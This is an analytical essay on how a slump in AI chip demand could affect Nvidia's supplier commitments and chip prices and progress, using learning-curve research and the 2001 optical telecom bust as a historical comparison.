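Nvidia expects revenue to grow about 75% in fiscal 2028. Based on its results and forecast for fiscal 2027, revenue would reach roughly $740 billion, and production would cost about $204 billion at the margin it expects. It has therefore committed to buy almost everything it expects to need that year.

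If revenue were $370 billion, half the forecast, and prices didn't change, about $100 billion of those parts would be surplus. That revenue would be only about 13% less than Nvidia expects for fiscal 2027. A fall of that size could therefore cause the company a serious problem, although it could use some parts later, resell memory or negotiate delays. In August its chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly told senior managers that he was worried about how much it had promised to buy (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*).

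These commitments would push prices down in a slump. Suppose that $8,000 of a chip's $10,000 production cost is for parts that Nvidia has to pay for either way. Nvidia would be $3,000 better off spending the other $2,000 to finish the chip and selling it for $5,000 than leaving the parts unused. It could therefore rationally sell below full cost until the parts ran out.

Nvidia's financial guarantees, however, give it a reason not to cut prices. To help customers borrow, Nvidia has backed a lease for OpenAI worth up to $105 billion and may support the resale value of chips and other assets behind up to $125 billion of loans, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Has Become a Banker to the AI Boom*. Cutting the price of new chips would lower the value of used ones, which could force Nvidia to pay out on the loans. Past slumps suggest that Nvidia would write off inventory before cutting prices.

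The slump's effect on suppliers would depend on whether Nvidia honoured its contracts with them. If it did, memory makers would keep their income for a year or two while Nvidia held the surplus. If Nvidia persuaded them to release it from the contracts, they would have to find other buyers for their output immediately.

### Learning curves

Cutting a margin moves money from sellers to buyers. Production costs themselves can also fall, and one long-standing theory links them to how much an industry has made. In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. Economists generalise this as

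unit cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−b)

The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, or 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a *b* of 0.32. In chip manufacturing, much of the learning is finding what causes defects and adjusting the machines to prevent them, so each wafer yields more working chips.

In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) estimated an average learning rate of 20% across seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. A company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one more. Little of what it learned carried over to the next generation.

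A fall in output slows learning more than one might expect. Suppose yearly output has been doubling for a long time and reaches 1 million chips this year:

1. Output in all earlier years adds up to about 1 million (500,000 + 250,000 + 125,000 and so on), so cumulative output is 2 million.
2. If growth continues, the industry makes 2 million chips next year, and cumulative output doubles to 4 million in one year.
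3. If yearly output instead drops to a quarter, or 250,000, the industry needs eight years to make the same 2 million chips.

With a 20% learning rate, unit cost would fall by 20% in one year in the first case and by an average of less than 3% a year in the second.

If manufacturers start learning almost from zero with each generation of chips, as Irwin and Klenow found, cumulative output doubles quickly at first even at low volume. But a generation that sells a quarter as many chips ends two doublings behind, so its last chips cost 1 ÷ 0.8², or 1.56 times, as much as they would have. Phone makers' orders would keep TSMC learning how to make transistors on its newest processes, but nobody outside AI buys enough HBM or very large packages to keep manufacturers learning how to make those.

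### Does volume make things cheaper?

Wright's formula fits many products well, but a good fit doesn't prove that output causes cost to fall. Lower prices also attract more buyers, which raises output. If research makes a product 20% cheaper every year while output happens to double every year, a chart of cost against output will show a 20% learning rate even if none of the savings came from experience making it.

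*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested several formulas for predicting costs, using data on the cost and output of 62 technologies. Wright's formula, which predicts cost from cumulative output, gave the best forecasts, but a formula that uses only the passage of time did almost as well. The two make nearly the same predictions when output grows at a steady rate, as it roughly did for most of the technologies. Their predictions differ when growth suddenly stops, as it could in a slump.

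The Second World War provides a better test, since governments ordered weapons because they needed them, not because prices had fallen. Using American wartime production data, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and the rest to a trend that continued regardless of output (*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, 2022).

Applying the three views to the example gives very different costs five years after output drops to a quarter, starting from $100:

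| Cause of falling costs | Cost after five years |
|---|---|
| Output only | $86 |
| Half output, half time | $53 |
| Time only | $33 |

If output had kept doubling, the cost would have been $33 in all three cases. The even split is the best-supported of the three, but its data come from ships, aircraft and other weapons, not chips. Someone also has to pay for the research behind the part that depends on time, so a slump could slow that part too.

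High volume can also reduce cost without any learning. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis estimates that SK hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit of HBM4 in 2027 and other large customers $3.70 to $4.10. For the 288 gigabytes in a Rubin GPU, the difference is about $1,700. Nvidia would lose some of its bargaining power if its orders shrank.

No one has measured a reliable learning rate for AI accelerators. Epoch AI's sales series begins in 2023 and uses a single price for each chip except the H100 and H200. For those two, cumulative sales rose from roughly 0.9 million at the end of 2023 to 4.3 million at the end of 2025, while the inflation-adjusted price fell 18%, or about 8% per doubling of cumulative sales. But the price is Epoch AI's assumption and includes Nvidia's margin, so it could have fallen because Blackwell chips were arriving, not because the H100 had become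 cheaper to make.

### Cheaper chips first, slower improvement later

If demand slumped, rental prices could drop within weeks, as they did for the B300, and purchase prices could drop within months if sellers had stock to clear. Designs already close to production would still come out over the next year or two, so buyers would notice fewer new designs only after that.

A price cut can therefore hide a slowdown for years. The next table gives the time until buyers would be worse off than if the boom had continued at 49% a year. It uses the 33% baseline from older graphics cards, the 20% estimate without their easiest gains, and no growth at all:

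| Immediate effect on prices | 33% growth afterwards | 20% growth | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin falls from 75% to 25% | 9.7 years | 5.1 years | 2.8 years |
| Margin falls from 75% to 50% | 6.1 years | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Price falls 13%, the most implied by the 2018 slump | 1.2 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |

The size of the initial price cut depends most on competition. If accelerator prices behave like memory prices, buyers could gain for most of a decade. If Nvidia writes off stock and keeps its prices up, as it did with graphics cards, slower chip progress would outweigh the discount within about a year. A halt to frontier training alone might barely lower prices, because customers who only run models were competing for chips in late 2026.

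Prices may also not stay as low as the table assumes. Sellers can restore their margins once weaker rivals have left and the surplus is gone, but they can't make up for the years in which they did less design work. Suppose Nvidia's margin fell to 25% and recovered to 60% after three years, during which chips improved by 20% a year. A dollar would then buy 2.8 times as much computing as before the slump, compared with 3.3 times if the boom had continued.

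## Optical components after the telecom bust of 2001

The 20% growth rate in that example is an assumption, because there has never been a large-scale halt in chip buying by AI companies. Makers of optical components, however, lost most of their orders after 2001. They make the lasers, modulators, amplifiers and detectors that send data through glass fibre. Their technology had been improving quickly, and phone and internet carriers had paid for most of that improvement.

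### The boom and the fall

Wavelength-division multiplexing sends several colours of light through one fibre, each carrying its own data stream. The first commercial systems reached the market in 1996, according to Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference*. Analysts and the press were soon repeating the carrier WorldCom's claim that internet traffic doubled every 90 to 100 days. In early 1998 the researcher Andrew Odlyzko reported that AT&T's internet traffic had only doubled during all of 1997.

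Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold a year. A carrier that built for two years of such growth, while its traffic doubled annually, would have about 40 times the capacity it needed.

By March 2001 the industry had about $250 billion in dubious loans for new fibre. Start-ups also drew heavy investment, and the number of companies exhibiting at OFC, the main fibre-optics conference, doubled in a year to 970. Between 1997 and 2001 Nortel, a Canadian equipment maker, bought several dozen companies, mostly start-ups, for $32 billion, paid largely in its own shares. Some of these companies had technology that barely worked, according to *Nortel doomed by tech blind spots, buying binge and failure to listen* (Henderson, 2015).

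JDS Uniphase, the largest optical component maker, sold $920 million of products in the quarter to March 2001 (Laser Focus World, *JDS Uniphase announces fourth-quarter results*). By the quarter to June 2003, its sales had fallen 83% to $161 million (JDS Uniphase, 2003). It cut its staff from 29,000 in early 2001 to 9,000 in July 2002 (Lightwave, *JDS Uniphase sales down 63%*, 2002), and to about 5,500 a year later.

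Nortel had over 94,500 employees at its peak in 2000, according to Comms Business' *Nortel*. By October 2001 it had announced nearly 50,000 job cuts (Ottawa Business Journal, 2016).

### What happened to research spending

The next table shows Nortel's research and development (R&D) spending as given by Henderson. The last column divides it by its share of revenue:

| Year | R&D, billion | Share of revenue | Implied revenue, billion |
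|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $5.9 | 13.2% | $45 |
| 2002 | $3.5 | 21.1% | $17 |
| 2005 | $2.2 | 17.6% | $13 |
| 2008 | $1.7 | 15.1% | $11 |

These figures are probably in Canadian dollars, since the US Department of Justice put Nortel's revenue in 2000 at just over $30 billion. Nortel protected research at first, cutting it by 41% in two years while revenue fell by 63%. But by 2008 research spending was down 72%, almost as much as revenue. The fall was smaller in US dollars because the Canadian dollar had risen.

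Nortel also moved its own research away from long-term ideas and towards existing and maturing products, according to a University of Ottawa study that Henderson describes.

JDS Uniphase cut R&D spending by 40%, from $255 million to $154 million, in the year to June 2003, while its sales fell 38%. Management said it had redirected research to "the most promising applications", according to Tech Monitor. Communications sales fell 58%, but sales of thin-film products, largely for other markets such as displays and security, rose 17% and made up half the total. Thin-film sales helped the company survive but didn't prevent the cut in research spending.

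Public money apparently didn't make up the shortfall either. In Laser Focus World's *OIDA/SPIE hope message “resonates” in Congress*, an industry representative said US government support for commercial optoelectronics research had declined over two decades, though he was asking for more of it.

### Speed, price and the length of the slump

Hecht reports that the busiest fibre routes carried 2.5 gigabits per second (Gb/s) on one wavelength by the mid-1990s, and that Lucent promised equipment for 10 Gb/s by the end of 1998. That is a fourfold gain in three or four years, or 40% to 60% a year. The tenfold gain from 10 to 100 Gb/s took much longer. Carriers had made more than 40 major deployments at 100 Gb/s by September 2012, according to InternetNews' *Ciena Advances 100G Deployments* (2012). Measured from 1998 to 2012, speed per wavelength grew about 18% a year, though the true rate was slightly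 higher because the first deployments came before 2012.

This slowdown resembles the assumed drop from 49% to 20% a year for AI chips. It only weakly supports that assumption, because speed per wavelength rises in a few large steps and the result depends on the dates chosen. The measure also leaves out the number of wavelengths in each fibre.

The bust hurt the move to 40 Gb/s most. Kim Roberts, who developed optical systems at Nortel, recalls in Ciena's *Coherent optical turns 5* that customers considered only the total cost per bit before 2001, but cared about the initial cost afterwards. A 40 Gb/s system would have saved them money over five years, but they didn't have the cash to build the new line it needed.

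Carriers' customers still benefited from the glut. *Deja view*, by the consulting firm Bain, reported that an oversupply of optical equipment had pushed bandwidth prices down significantly. Bandwidth became cheaper while the technology behind it improved more slowly, and the earlier price examples suggest the same could happen with AI chips.

The slump lasted most of a decade. Tom Mock of the equipment maker Ciena had only just come through the "nuclear winter" when the 2008 financial crisis began, according to Gazettabyte's *Ciena's Tom Mock reflects on a career in telecom*. Attendance at OFC, an optical communications conference, fell from 37,806 in 2001 to 15,023 in 2003 and was 11,617 in 2012, between the levels of 1999 and 2000. Attendance is only a rough guide, because investors raised the numbers during the boom and many visitors in 2002 were looking for jobs.

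### Why companies turned away from integrated lasers

In April 2001 JDS Uniphase announced it would move some manufacturing to China (E-Commerce Times' *JDS Uniphase Falls on Outlook, Job Cuts*). Many of its competitors also moved production to East Asia. *Changing Paths* (Fuchs and Kirchain, 2007) studied how these moves affected integrated photonics, which puts several optical parts on one chip.

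Fuchs and Kirchain collected data from 23 companies and conducted more than 100 interviews. Sixteen of the companies were component makers, which together held over half the market in 2005. Fuchs and Kirchain used factory records to build a model that adds up the cost of labour, materials and equipment at each production step and accounts for faulty devices.

They compared two ways to make a laser with a modulator, which varies the laser's light to encode data. The older design uses two separate chips in one package. The newer one combines them on a single chip, which saves packaging, assembly and testing. At 30,000 units a year, integration saved $92 per device in the United States, or 14%. Moving the older design to East Asia saved $193. Those savings imply roughly the following costs:

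| Design | Made in the US | Made in East Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Separate laser and modulator | $657 | $464 |
| Integrated laser and modulator | $565 | $381, if it were possible |

The integrated device was cheaper than the old design if both were made in the same place, but companies couldn't yet make it in East Asia. Even in the United States, only 2.3% of the devices worked, and days could pass without a working one. Engineers had to visit the production line several times a day. In practice, companies therefore chose between making the new design in the United States for $565 and the old one in East Asia for $464, and most chose the old one.

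Better yields could have reversed this. If 3.3% of the integrated devices had worked, a US factory would have had to start about 30 devices for each good one instead of 43, and the new design would have been cheaper at any volume. But raising yields would have taken time and money, while moving abroad cut costs sooner. Companies also couldn't afford to do both, because a factory needed to make about 30,000 devices a year to be efficient, and that was the entire market for these devices in 2001.

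The East Asian costs are estimates because none of the companies that supplied data on making laser chips made them there. Fuchs and Kirchain instead applied regional differences they had seen in assembly plants. *Design for Location?*, the version they published in 2010, also concludes that the new designs were no longer financially worthwhile once production moved.

Patent data support the finding. *Gains from others' losses* (Yang, Nugent and Fuchs, 2016) followed 28 leading US makers of optical telecom components and the inventors who patented there. Companies that moved production abroad patented less in integrated photonics but more in everything else. Most of the inventors who left joined companies outside the industry and stopped working on integrated photonics. A significant minority of the departing inventors who had worked on integrated photonics went to one company that kept production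 in the United States and later dominated the field.

This is a correlation, and companies that had already lost interest in integration may have been the most willing to move. *Does Offshoring Production Reduce Innovation?* gives stronger evidence of cause because it uses an outside change that allowed Taiwanese companies to move production of certain products abroad. Their patenting related to those products fell and stayed lower. New-product inventions declined sharply, with no significant effect on inventions that improve manufacturing.

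The pressure on costs applies to AI chips too. After a slump, a new accelerator with poor early yields would have to compete with an older one whose maker had already solved its production problems. The effect of moving factories doesn't apply directly, because Nvidia already designs its chips in one country and has them made in another.

### What revived the field

The technology that ended the stall was coherent transmission. Earlier systems switched light on and off, and the receiver measured only its brightness. A typical 100 Gb/s coherent system works as follows:

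1. The transmitter shifts the light wave to one of four positions, called phases, which encodes two bits. It does this separately for two orientations of the wave, so each pulse carries four bits.
2. The receiver mixes the incoming light with light from its own laser, which reveals the phase as well as the brightness.
3. A signal-processing chip separates the two orientations and corrects the smearing that builds up over a long fibre.

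Carrying 100 Gb/s then takes about 25 billion pulses per second instead of 100 billion. Because the chip corrects the smearing, carriers could raise the speed of lines they already owned. The slump had made this the main requirement because customers would no longer pay for new lines, which also led Roberts's team to look for a new direction after 2001.

Bell Labs tested 100 Gb/s on a working Verizon link in Florida in 2007, according to IEEE ComSoc's *2016 OCP Summit* (2016). InternetNews credits Nortel with the first vendor demonstration of 100 Gb/s coherent technology, in 2008. This seems to conflict with Henderson's statement that Nortel released no significant new products between 2002 and 2009, although a demonstration is not yet a product in wide use.

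Coherent transmission drew heavily on people who had stayed in the field. Kim Roberts worked on Nortel's original 10 Gb/s system and later on coherent systems of 40, 100 and 400 Gb/s (Optica's *Kim Roberts*). Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, and Ciena bought its optical and Ethernet business for $774 million the next year. Ciena agreed to take on at least 85% of the unit's staff, or 2,000 people (InternetNews' *Ciena Wins Nortel Carrier Ethernet, Optical Unit*). Mock told the trade site Gazettabyte that the 40 and 100 Gb/s technology was key to the deal and that Ciena had made sure the core team was still there.

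The technology also needed fast, cheap signal-processing chips. PC and phone buyers had funded better silicon manufacturing throughout the slump, so optical engineers could use advances their own customers hadn't paid for.

Later growth came from large cloud data centres, which became a major market for optical components only after the bust. Integrated photonics has a new use in co-packaged optics, which Nvidia and Meta presented at a 2025 conference (Gazettabyte's *ECOC 2025 industry reflections*).

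### How far the case applies to AI chips

Unused capacity held back optical sales for years, and idle accelerators could do the same. Carriers had too much fibre before the bust, whereas AI chips were scarce in late 2026, so a surplus would appear only if demand fell. Accelerators also have shorter lives than fibre, which can last for decades. The time needed to absorb a surplus is

years = log(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ log((1 + demand growth) ÷ share of capacity kept each year)

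Suppose demand drops to a quarter of capacity and then grows 50% a year. If owners keep every chip, the surplus lasts 3.4 years. If they retire a fifth of their chips each year, it lasts 2.2 years. Chips' shorter lives therefore suggest a faster recovery than in telecoms, but owners might delay retiring chips while they struggled to afford new ones.

Carriers could increase the capacity of unused fibre by replacing the equipment at each end, so the surplus fibre could create demand for new components. Owners of old accelerators can improve them only with software, so a surplus of accelerators would create less demand for new hardware.

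A few cloud and AI companies buy most accelerators, so decisions by some of them could suddenly stop a large share of orders. However, the largest buyers have other profitable businesses and are less likely to go bankrupt than the carriers that borrowed to build networks.

Vendor financing could make a downturn deeper. Lucent and Nortel lent money to carriers that bought their equipment, and lost both sales and loans when those carriers failed. Nvidia has guaranteed leases and loans for its customers, so if they fail, it could similarly lose sales and have to pay on the guarantees.

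AI chip companies are much larger than the component makers were. Nvidia has more cash than JDS Uniphase had, but less relative to its research budget. In June 2003, JDS Uniphase had $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for eight years of R&D at that year's rate. Nvidia's $57 billion would cover about two years of its current R&D. JDS Uniphase still cut research by 40%, so having enough cash to keep developing products through a slump doesn't guarantee that a company will do so.

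In a downturn, Nvidia's gross margin may matter more than its cash. If that margin stayed at 50%, Nvidia could lose 90% of its data-centre revenue and still cover its operating expenses. JDS Uniphase's gross margin in the year to June 2002 was −7%, or 9% without special charges. With a 9% margin, Nvidia would need about $100 billion in quarterly revenue to cover the same expenses, nearly as much as its data-centre business brings in now. Nvidia's margin should hold up better than JDS Uniphase's did, because Nvidia can order fewer chips from TSMC, while JDS Uniphase had to pay for 16 factories of its own. But the $390 billion that Nvidia has promised its suppliers would remove part of that advantage.
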